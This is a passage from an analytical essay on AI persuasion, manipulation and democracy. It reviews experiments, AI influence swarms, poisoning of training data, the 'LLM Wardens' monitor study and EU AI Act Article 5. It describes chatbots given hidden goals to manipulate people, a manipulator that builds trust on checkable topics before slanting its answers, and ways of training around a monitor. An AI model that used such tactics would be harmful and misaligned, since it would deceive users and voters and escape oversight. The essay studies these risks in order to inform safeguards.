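On policy questions, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Yet the two versions did not differ clearly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. The manipulative instructions did make a difference elsewhere, for example in getting people to switch to a different supplement. Results from India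 differed from the British and American results on almost every measure. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments, which took place in Britain and the United States.

A ban on guilt, fear and false urgency would therefore leave much of AI's persuasive power intact. The systems that beat the debaters were instructed to provide information, and it is unclear whether making 37 claims in 15 minutes amounts to manipulation. The claims are reasons of a sort, and a person could check them given a few hours. But during the conversation, people could hardly tell the true claims from the false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated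 as strongly with false claims as with true ones. The same borderline case arises under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI.

### How far away is the strong sense?

The result that comes closest to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense is from people who initially opposed a proposal. Of those who talked to AI, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

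Converting nearly half of your opponents in 14 minutes is impressive, but the debaters had picked these proposals because they expected to argue for them well, and nobody in the conversation presented the other side. Reasonable people also disagree about these proposals. Persuading someone to support a different housing policy is much easier than persuading them that Scotland has no coastline, and a persuader in the strong sense would have to do both.

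Evidence seems to protect people somewhat against AI manipulation, though less than researchers once hoped. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

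The second experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to testing whether one system can move people in either direction, because the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Depending on the model, they raised support for the two policies by 17 to 26 points among opponents and reduced it by 8 to 12 points among supporters. The systems could persuade people toward either side, but were about twice as effective for the more liberal one. The reason is unclear, since the two groups started with opposite views and may have differed in how easily they changed their minds. Votes won this way would still be some evidence about a policy, though weak.

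Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a system combining every advantage they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Larger models alone would not increase the effect much. If the trend continued in a straight line, raising the average effect from 10.6 points to 50 would take about 25 tenfold increases in computation, which is implausible. Better training methods could do more, and we can't tell from these experiments where those gains would stop. Nor did anyone test a companion with a voice, a face and years of shared history. Superhuman persuasion in the strong sense remains a conjecture about systems unlike the ones in these studies.

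### From one conversation to an electorate

An AI far short of the strong sense could still decide a referendum, if it reached enough people and its influence lasted long enough.

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated the proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found more persistence over a shorter period, with about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month.

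Most people's opinions drift back, but temporary persuasion can still decide a vote. If a chatbot talks enough voters out of supporting a safeguard the week before a referendum, the safeguard fails even if they all change their minds back later. Fading influence matters more for slow decisions, and for whether the public could still adopt a safeguard after missing an earlier chance. It is also unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day might never have a few months away from it for the effect to wear off.

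The main reason to doubt that AI can swing elections is the difficulty of reaching voters. Simon and Altay point out that campaigns have spent enormous sums on persuasion with little effect. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study, a campaign showed persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. People have little attention for politics and prefer sources they already trust. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but voters already had more than they could read.

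The 2026 American campaigns support this so far. Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos, a company that sells AI texting, messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race and had just over 10,000 conversations. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that another company, Vector Political, sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both companies had about one conversation for every hundred people messaged or texts sent.

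If each Wisconsin conversation had raised support by 20 points, as the immigration chats did in the experiment, ten thousand conversations would have won over about 2,000 people, or 0.2 percent of the million who got a text. A ban on manipulative chatbots that lost by 54 to 46 would have needed 4 percent of voters to switch.

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach perhaps twenty times as many people as a texting campaign, and its users start the conversations themselves. According to the Pew survey that McQue cites, about 42 percent of Americans who use chatbots search for information with them, or roughly a fifth of all adults. If a company had its chatbot argue against the ban to all of them, with the same 20-point effect, opinion in the whole electorate would move by about 4 points, which could turn a 54 to 46 victory for the ban into a tie. This is an extreme case, because it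 assumes that all these people discuss the measure at length just before voting, hear nothing from the other side and never notice what the company is doing.

Voters could also be easier to sway on a ballot measure about chatbots than in a presidential race. Many people choose candidates out of party loyalty, but few have long-held views on how companion apps should be designed. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that AI-generated content could have more impact where voters have little other information.

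### Is public debate still unassisted?

In a literal sense, unassisted deliberation has already ended in some places, because some voters now discuss politics with the kind of AI system that out-argues expert humans, at least in text. Campaigns use these systems even when their candidates dislike AI. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". He has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people have not accepted, yet his campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. Without the technology, an underdog would struggle to talk to more people than volunteers can reach.

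Voters often can't tell who is behind a message. Javaid reported in July that California and North Dakota required campaigns to tell people in the first message if they were talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey might soon require disclosure too. Disclosure gives people a chance to stop replying, but it may not make the arguments less persuasive to those who keep replying. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their persuasive effect so far.

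None of the experiments recruited legislators or lobbyists, so their results apply to these groups only by analogy. A lobbying firm could use AI to write better briefings, and a legislator's staff could use it to summarise them. Republican strategists already use AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and scan millions of social media sites for shifts in opinion, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). But AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, so a politician who relies on such scans could respond to opinions that no voter holds, even if no voter has been persuaded of anything.

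In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could do this deliberately. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in varied voices, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator might run thousands of these accounts. People judge ideas partly by how many others seem to hold them, so a crowd of apparently independent supporters could be persuasive even without good arguments. Experiments with one person and one chatbot would not detect this effect.

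The accounts could also harass journalists, academics and politicians until they withdrew from public life, which would damage public debate without changing anyone's opinion. Once people know that fake crowds exist, they may dismiss real ones. If thousands of parents campaigned for limits on companion chatbots, opponents could call them bots, and the parents would struggle to prove otherwise.

Schroeder and colleagues make clear that most of this is a forecast. Their main historical example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, only weakly supports the case for alarm. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could remove some of the limits that came from relying on human labour, but a campaign would still have to get people's attention.

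The evidence is firmer for attempts to reach people through the chatbots they already use. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are really intended for the software that collects text for training language models. If that works, a voter who has never visited these sites could receive the network's claims from a chatbot they trust.

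Simon and Altay still have the stronger argument about past elections. They reviewed the 2024 elections and found that AI had much less influence than older problems, such as politicians willing to lie. But some of their evidence is now dated, including studies in which AI was no more persuasive than the best existing messages and a survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news. They also argue that voters are hard to mislead because most people rely on a few trusted sources, and they expect chatbots to gain some of that trust as they become more accurate and widely used. A chatbot that became one of those sources would no longer have to compete for attention, and could make voters easier to mislead.

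Claim 3 holds as long as people can still find out when someone has misled them, and organise in response. The experiments show that individuals are bad at noticing this during a conversation, but they can get help from others. Journalists caught chatbots giving voters wrong information before the 2026 midterms, and nothing in the evidence suggests that people have lost the ability to organise. So the claim still looks true. Its weak point is that conversations with a chatbot are private and different for every voter, so a rival campaign can't see and reply to them as it can to a television advertisement. A company that tilted its answers slightly against a safeguard could be hard to catch before the vote unless outsiders were already testing its chatbot.

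## Does the chance to act early close?

Claim 4 is that public deliberation, even if it is still free enough today, won't stay that way and will be hard to restore. If the claim is false, there is much less reason to hurry. A state that could pass the same safeguard in either 2027 or 2036 would lose nine years of protection by waiting, but it would know far more about what it was regulating.

### Why some problems can't wait for better AI

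Early work on a problem may be wasted if later AI can solve it much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than people can, a manual search today achieves little. They accept that many problems are like this, but give four reasons why others aren't, all of them relevant to persuasion.

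AI might disrupt a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption competently. This has arguably begun with persuasion, since AI systems already out-argue champion debaters by text, while tools for detecting a slanted chatbot are mostly still experimental. But this supports only temporary safeguards, because if better AI will eventually handle the problem, a rule that expires in five years would be enough.

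Early decisions also tend to last. The most recent significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Companies are now making many of the decisions about AI persuasion that might last, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or challenges them, and whether it helps a politician who wants advice on advancing their own narrow interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse think standards written for today's models could carry over to much more capable advisers. Bad standards could carry over too. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses about a good future risks building in errors that nobody can see yet.

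Institutions take years to build, and AI may not speed up the negotiations to create them much. A body that audited chatbots for manipulation would need staff, legal powers and access to the companies' systems. It would also need a record of how people reason without superhuman persuaders, which researchers can collect only while people unexposed to them are easy to find. If nearly every adult consults a persuasive chatbot daily by 2030, researchers will have no good comparison group, and no later technology could recover the missing data.

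Finally, people may accept limits more readily before they know who will gain power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They argue that either country would value a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources afterwards more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Both could therefore sign a deal now that the winner would refuse after the race. Similarly, if five companies were equally likely to build the strongest persuader, each might accept a rule against lobbying customers through chatbots rather than take a one-in-five chance of dominating public opinion.

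That works only while the companies think their chances are similar, and a company with a popular chatbot and a technical lead already has a good idea of where it will stand. But a safeguard can be an ordinary law, which doesn't need every company's agreement. Once one company pulls ahead, the other four have even more reason to want limits on its persuasive AI, though they may be less able to get them if the leader can already influence voters and legislators.

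### Changing beliefs and changing preferences

MacAskill and Moorhouse list epistemic disruption, meaning damage to people's ability to reason individually and together, among the problems to prepare for now. It seems odd, then, that they see limited value in preparing now for technology that shapes human preferences. They expect this technology, like nanotechnology, to arrive late in a period of very fast AI-driven progress, and suggest only that at least some people develop expertise in it.

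The two positions are consistent if the technologies are different enough. Persuasion works through messages, and the chatbots that send them already exist. Technology that altered preferences directly, perhaps with drugs or implants, would need science that nobody has yet, so a law written for it today would be mostly guesswork. Companion chatbots blur this distinction, because someone who talks to one every evening for ten years may end up wanting different things through conversation alone.

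The order of arrival also matters for Claim 4. The best reason to think that lost judgment could never be recovered is that people whose preferences have been deliberately locked in may not want them changed. Ordinary persuasion seems to wear off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the order, chatbots will damage public judgment while it can still be repaired, before the technology that could make the damage permanent arrives.

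Advocates of early action would then have two deadlines, one for chatbots and one for preference-shaping. Missing the first would be harmful but perhaps not irreversible. They would still need to consider preference-shaping before it went on sale. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that some chances to prevent the lock-in of values will close before superintelligence can help.

### Persuaders may be easier to train than defenders

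In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, made an earlier version of Barnes's point that persuasion is easy to train because a developer can check whether it worked. He used it as a reason to expect manipulators to stay ahead of defenders. A defensive system has to stop manipulation while letting useful arguments through, and it is unclear how anyone would label the examples to train it on.

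People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but then they would stop learning. They would even have to cut off their friends, who might be repeating an AI's arguments. Dai also thought that people with simple goals would have an advantage over people unsure of their values. For example, a company that wants a ballot measure to fail can aim its system at that result, while a voter still deciding what to think about companion chatbots can't tell a protective assistant which conclusions to defend.

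Training a persuader may be harder than this suggests. Human test subjects are slow and expensive, and a system that practises on other AI systems may learn tricks that work only on them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues partly avoided these problems by training a model to predict which replies would persuade people, but that model learned from opinions recorded straight after a conversation. A developer who wanted changes of mind that lasted a year would have to wait a year to score each attempt. Dai's asymmetry is therefore strongest for persuasion that wears off.

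Dai has since argued that defending people may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. He thinks this could take decades, judging by the slow progress of similar fields, and he favours pausing AI development for long enough to do it. In June 2026, Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, interviewed him on topics including superhuman persuasion, the need for metaphilosophy, and whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

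The chance to act early might close because an argument about how people should live can't be tested the way a developer tests a program, by running it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally impossible to verify but still sees reasons to think AI could do philosophy well. Even a correct theory of good reasoning would have to win public acceptance, and many people would presumably judge it by whether it supported what they already believed. If only a superhuman persuader could convince them, the legitimacy regress would start again.

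Dai probably asks for more than a useful defence needs. Courts set aside wills and contracts for fraud or undue influence without a theory of philosophy, and they handle many clear cases even if they miss subtle ones. But if he is partly right, safeguards adopted in the next few years can't depend on a reliable test for manipulation in difficult cases. A cap on the length and speed of a chatbot's messages, for example, wouldn't need such a test.

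### A second AI that reads the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that needs no general theory of manipulation. Their "warden" is a second AI system that reads a person's conversation with a chatbot and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. It can't block messages or see the chatbot's private reasoning, and the person can ignore its advice.

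The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave each four decisions to make with an AI assistant's help. Participants chose between two job candidates, decided how much access to their files a coding assistant should have, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it helped without a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden for all four tasks, and the rest had none. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

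Participants made the choice the manipulative assistant was steering them toward 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The first figure includes people who would have made that choice anyway, so it overstates the assistant's influence, but the difference is good evidence that the warden helped. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point reduction for hiring could have been due to chance.

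The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, and participants advised by those assistants made the right decision 8.6 points less often than they did without the warden. In the hiring task, it often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer participants. When honest assistants recommended the fund with the best expected return, it sometimes treated this as possible manipulation and reinforced the fears of people who were already worried about the worst case.

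Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions between AI systems in 14 situations, including voting. Manipulators achieved their goals in 34.7 percent of cases without a warden, 13.5 percent with a warden only as capable as the AI it was protecting, and 10.8 percent with a warden as capable as the manipulator. A defender can apparently be well behind the attacker and still provide most of the protection that an equally capable one would, which is encouraging if Dai is right that attackers will stay ahead. However, AI targets are a poor substitute for people, and no single model predicted the human participants' decisions well.

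The experiment is a partial answer to Dai's argument. Because the researchers had planted the hidden goals, they could measure how often a warden defeated manipulators and how often it hindered honest assistants. Developers could train wardens on the same two measures, but they would need to know the right decision in each case, such as which fund has the best expected return. The warden helped least with hiring, which depends more on weighing different strengths. Voting on a ballot measure is more like hiring than investing, and there is no agreed list of correct votes to train a warden on.

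No one had trained the manipulators to get past the warden, either. If millions of people used the same warden, a manipulator could practise against it until it no longer warned them. A warden also persuades people. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and it is not yet clear how much of its effect came from its advice rather than from simply putting them on their guard.

A company that supplied both the chatbot and the warden that checks it for manipulation could decide what its customers heard and what they were suspicious of. A useful early safeguard might therefore be a right for users to let independent software read their conversations, because a chatbot company could otherwise block wardens made by others.

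### Honest competitors and public scandals

Competition might also protect people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an open market to favour honest models, on the stated assumption that users prefer them. But users can reward honesty only when they can recognise it, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. People will notice if a chatbot gives them the wrong train time, but not if it leaves out one drawback of a ballot measure. Independent tests with published results could help, as crash tests do for car buyers.

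AI systems could also earn trust by making forecasts that people can check later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this trust could extend to questions that are harder to check. That would be good if the system was honest throughout, but a patient manipulator would use the same strategy. It would answer accurately on checkable topics like the weather and slightly slant its answers on matters like a referendum.

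Some evidence suggests that AI can repair beliefs as well as distort them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), a podcast conversation, covered both this kind of lasting correction and chatbots' ability to shift voters. The corrections show that false beliefs need not be permanent, but someone who trusts a manipulative chatbot has little reason to start a long conversation with a different one.

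People may also give up their defences gradually and for sensible reasons. The forum discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the point that those who distrust their AI will work more slowly and may lose out to those who don't. A legislator's aide who checks every line of an AI briefing will produce fewer briefings than an aide who checks none. Others may instead stop listening to arguments altogether, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. They would be hard to manipulate, but also hard to convince that they needed a safeguard.

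Sometimes a scandal makes a law possible after years of failure. In 1962 an American bill to tighten drug regulation was struggling until newspapers reported on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Congress passed a strengthened bill within months. But those injuries were visible, and doctors could trace them to a pill. Someone manipulated by a chatbot looks like anyone else who has changed their mind, so a scandal about manipulation would probably require an insider or a leaked document.

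### Blinding lasers and cigarette advertising

In October 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons before armies regularly used them. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ban took effect in 1998. By 1995 the United States had been developing laser weapons that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. More than 100 countries have since joined the treaty. It shows that governments can agree on limits before a technology comes into regular use, though this agreement took nine years.

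Blinding lasers were easier to restrict early than AI persuasion would be. Armies gave up little because they had plenty of other weapons, whereas AI companies would have much more to lose from limits on persuasion. The injury from lasers was also easy to define, and the treaty specifies how poor a victim's eyesight must be to count as blindness. People disagree about what counts as an injury from persuasion. Most importantly, lasers could not affect the delegates' opinions of lasers, but persuasive AI could affect the opinions of the people deciding whether to limit it.

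The treaty covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies can keep using lasers to measure distances. A similar rule for AI would cover a chatbot built to manipulate voters but not a general-purpose one that became manipulative because its developer trained it to keep users talking. The treaty is therefore stronger evidence that early agreement is possible than that the same wording would work for AI.

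Tobacco is closer to the case of AI because the industry relied mainly on persuasion. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers disputing that the link was proven and promising to fund research. They worked for decades to make the science look unsettled, and one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television and radio until January 1971. The largest companies did not agree to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising until 1998, when they reached a settlement with 46 states after lawsuits and leaked documents.

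The public and legislators eventually recovered their judgment despite the tobacco industry's persuasion. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to roughly 11 percent in recent years. But the delay did great harm. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. The tobacco case suggests that a missed chance to act can return, but the deaths show why someone might not want to rely on that.

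From 1967, American regulators required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to also give airtime to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell until 1970, then rose slightly over the next few years, after the broadcasting ban had removed the advertisements and most of the opposing messages had also disappeared. Other things changed in those years, so this doesn't prove that the opposing messages worked better than the ban, but it is a reason to consider safeguards that guarantee people an opposing voice, such as a warden, alongside those that restrict the persuader.

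Recovery from AI manipulation may be harder than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Independent researchers could count the deaths from smoking, but nobody keeps a register of manipulated opinions. Tobacco companies funded scientists and lobbied politicians, but they didn't also supply the assistant that doctors, journalists and senators used to look up the evidence, as an AI company could.

### How to tell what kind of window it is

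The chance to act early could close suddenly. If most voters relied on two or three chatbots, a single update could make them much more persuasive before anyone outside the companies had tested it. Or the chance could shrink gradually as more people came to trust chatbots they couldn't check, which would make each campaign for a safeguard a little harder to win. It could also close and reopen years later, as it did with tobacco.

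How long a legislature can safely wait depends on whether the opportunity to act shrinks gradually, ends suddenly, or disappears for a time and then returns. Suppose a good safeguard has a 50 percent chance of passing now. If that chance falls by a tenth of its value each year, it will be about 40 percent after two years. The overall chance of success after two years is also about 40 percent if the opportunity instead has a one-in-ten chance each year of ending completely. But legislators can notice a gradual decline after a year and speed up, whereas a sudden end may come without warning. If the opportunity disappears for twenty years and then returns, delay causes twenty years of harm instead of a permanent loss.

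Fading effects, the warden results and the history of tobacco all suggest that the chance to act early is more likely to narrow gradually, and possibly recover, than to close suddenly and permanently. But none of this evidence involves a persuader that most people have consulted every day for years.

Researchers could check whether the chance to act early is shrinking by testing how well outsiders catch a dishonest chatbot. Each year they could secretly tilt some test chatbots against an invented ballot measure and pay journalists and auditors to find the tilted ones. If the detection rate fell from 90 percent to 80 and then 70, the chance would be shrinking gradually. If it fell from 90 percent to 10 with one new model, that would suggest the chance could disappear suddenly. This warning would be useful only if researchers could test the model before its public release.

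The chance to act may reopen if people who have long been under a persuader's influence can regain some independence. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of long-term AI companion users to stop for three months, then compare how the two halves judged a proposed limit on companions. If the two groups differed, a state might be able to restore some independence by requiring a break before a vote. If both groups still opposed the limit, it would be hard to tell whether the companions had changed them permanently or they simply liked having companions.

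If legislatures sometimes pass strong limits on AI persuasion that the largest AI companies oppose, that is also evidence that the chance to act early has not fully closed. Repeated defeats would be harder to interpret, because some of the bills might deserve to fail.

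## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Claim 5 is that rules written now can apply to a danger that arises later. The leading test case is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The article bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. It probably covers a companion app that drains a lonely person's savings, but probably not a chatbot that persuades enough voters to decide a referendum, which is the danger behind the legitimacy regress.

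### How the wording changed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The draft's main ban covered only "subliminal techniques", which influence people without their noticing. A second ban covered systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both applied only when someone used the system to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann, 2023) compares this draft with the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

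Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the main ban and extended it to the manipulation of groups and to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. It also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which covered financial losses but excluded minor harms of every kind. Finally, it required that the system appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision.

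The main ban in the 2021 draft covered subliminal techniques, so it would have missed nearly every chatbot in the persuasion experiments, whose messages are in plain view. Zhong and colleagues found that researchers still disagree about whether subliminal messages work at all, and that there was no concrete evidence of AI using them. The drafters had therefore targeted a technique that may hardly work and overlooked open persuasion, which does work. They could correct this easily because the bill was still under negotiation. The episode counts against Claim 5 because the wording looked dated within two years, but it also shows that legislators can find broader wording once they have seen the technology.

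The final text keeps most of Parliament's version but is narrower in two places. It requires harm to be "reasonably likely" rather than just "likely". Parliament had also wanted to ban systems that exploit a person's known or predicted personality traits, but the final list of vulnerabilities leaves these out. A system that identifies gullible users and targets them is therefore banned only if it violates another part of the article.

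### What an authority has to prove

The Act does not define its main terms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) clarify some of them, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. To enforce the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to prove that all of its conditions are met.

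For the ban to apply, the system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission considers a technique manipulative if it aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. This includes influence that people notice but can't resist. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A chatbot that makes things up by accident usually doesn't count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. However, providers get less leeway in sensitive areas such as health and elections.

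The ban uses the word "purposefully", but no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them gets better ratings from the people who train it. The ban applies if the system has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. This makes the ban more useful against later AI, since a company that trains a chatbot to keep users talking may unintentionally train it to manipulate them. However, the Commission would excuse "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider had taken suitable precautions.

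The distortion must also be material, meaning that the system substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority can act before this happens if it is likely to happen. It normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it can consider a particular person if the manipulation is tailored to them. The Commission mentions that manipulation can distort how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act still requires a decision, so a system that changes only what people believe is outside the ban until they act on the belief.

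Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to someone else. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It judges whether harm is significant by how severe and lasting it is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. It also mentions harm to society, but mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals.

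Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful in itself, but EU law does not. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, which is legal because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, an AI system that secretly manipulated voters into adopting an excellent safeguard would probably not violate Article 5, even though their agreement would be worthless.

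The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Because these violations carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the resulting threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

### Vulnerable groups and exempt governments

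Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority must show that the system exploited the vulnerability and distorted behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or prove that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a system that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes.

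Article 5(1)(b) looks like a promising model for regulating stronger persuaders, because an authority has less to explain about how the system works on its victims. But it protects only the listed groups, and a strong enough persuader would make everyone vulnerable. The Commission excludes loneliness from the list because anyone can be lonely. By that logic, Article 5(1)(b) would give the least protection to weaknesses that everyone shares, although exploiting loneliness can still violate Article 5(1)(a).

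The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the same system also serves another purpose, such as ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. A governing party would struggle to claim the exemption for a referendum campaign. But the Court of Justice has defined national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political or social structures. A security service might rely on that definition to run an AI system that talked citizens out of joining a protest movement. Article 5 would not prohibit this, though other laws might.

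### A customer, a voter and an unexplained adviser

Three imaginary cases show how the conditions work together. Martin, who is 45 and lonely after a divorce, has a companion app that tells him it feels hurt when he doesn't buy it gifts, and he spends €6,000 of his modest savings on them in a year. A campaign's chatbot talks to 200,000 voters before a referendum on limiting political chatbots, and wins over many of them with dozens of accurate facts. An AI financial adviser gets most of its customers to move their pensions into its owner's poorly performing investment fund, yet experts who read the conversations find only polite, apparently ordinary advice.

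| Condition | Companion app | Campaign chatbot | Unexplained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Met: it exploits emotional dependency | Probably fails if it is open about its aim | Unknown |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Met | Doubtful: it changes votes, perhaps fairly | Probably met |
| Impaired ability to decide | Probably met | Doubtful | Met if the evidence makes no difference to customers |
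| Significant harm | Met if the losses are large | Probably fails | Met |
| Likely result | Illegal | Legal | Uncertain |

Martin's case is the easiest. The Commission describes a very similar one, in which a chatbot exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements and pushes them into seriously harmful spending. But if the app took only €10 a month from Martin, his loss would probably be too small for the ban to apply. The number of victims counts towards significance, but the Commission also says the effect on each person must be significant. So a company might take €10 a month from each of a million lonely people without breaking the ban. Consumer law, which has no such threshold, would still apply. Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help Martin, though it could protect a 15-year-old using the same app.

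The campaign chatbot is harder to classify because accurate facts can still deceive. The Court of Justice has held in a consumer case that correct information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision, and the Commission treats consumer law as a useful guide to Article 5. An authority could reasonably call the chatbot deceptive if it posed as a neutral voting guide while its owner stood to lose money from the measure.

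An openly partisan chatbot is closer to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which is transparent about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge it. The Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person. This distinction is little help in politics, because voters are themselves deciding whether a measure would benefit them.

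It would also be difficult to show that the chatbot left voters less able to make an informed decision, since many of them would know more after the conversation. An authority could still argue that it did, because the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and few voters know how much a stream of facts from a chatbot can sway them. But a strict reading of this requirement would make almost any conversation with a persuasive chatbot suspect.

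The harm requirement is the biggest obstacle. Voting differently than one otherwise would have isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. An authority could reply that the Act exists partly to protect democracy, and that the Commission names elections as a setting where false output can have serious consequences. Still, that argument would be a stretch, and harm would remain an obstacle even if the chatbot had invented half its facts.

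A separate EU regulation on political advertising fills part of this gap. Where it applies, it requires campaigns to label their ads as political and to get people's explicit consent before using personal data to target them online. But tailoring messages to individuals adds little to AI's persuasiveness, so targeting rules would leave most of the chatbot's persuasive power intact.

With the financial adviser, the harm is obvious, so the case depends on whether it uses a banned technique. Customers don't know how the adviser influences them, which fits the Commission's description of subliminal influence. But people often can't say how a charming salesman won them over either. An authority that couldn't name a technique would have to infer one from the results. The Commission allows authorities to consider data on how a system changes behaviour in real life. It also notes that a system's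 opacity may affect the conclusion about what caused the harm, but doesn't say in which direction. The adviser's owner would argue that a ban on certain techniques can't apply when nobody has identified one, and the Commission's preference for a narrow reading would support this.

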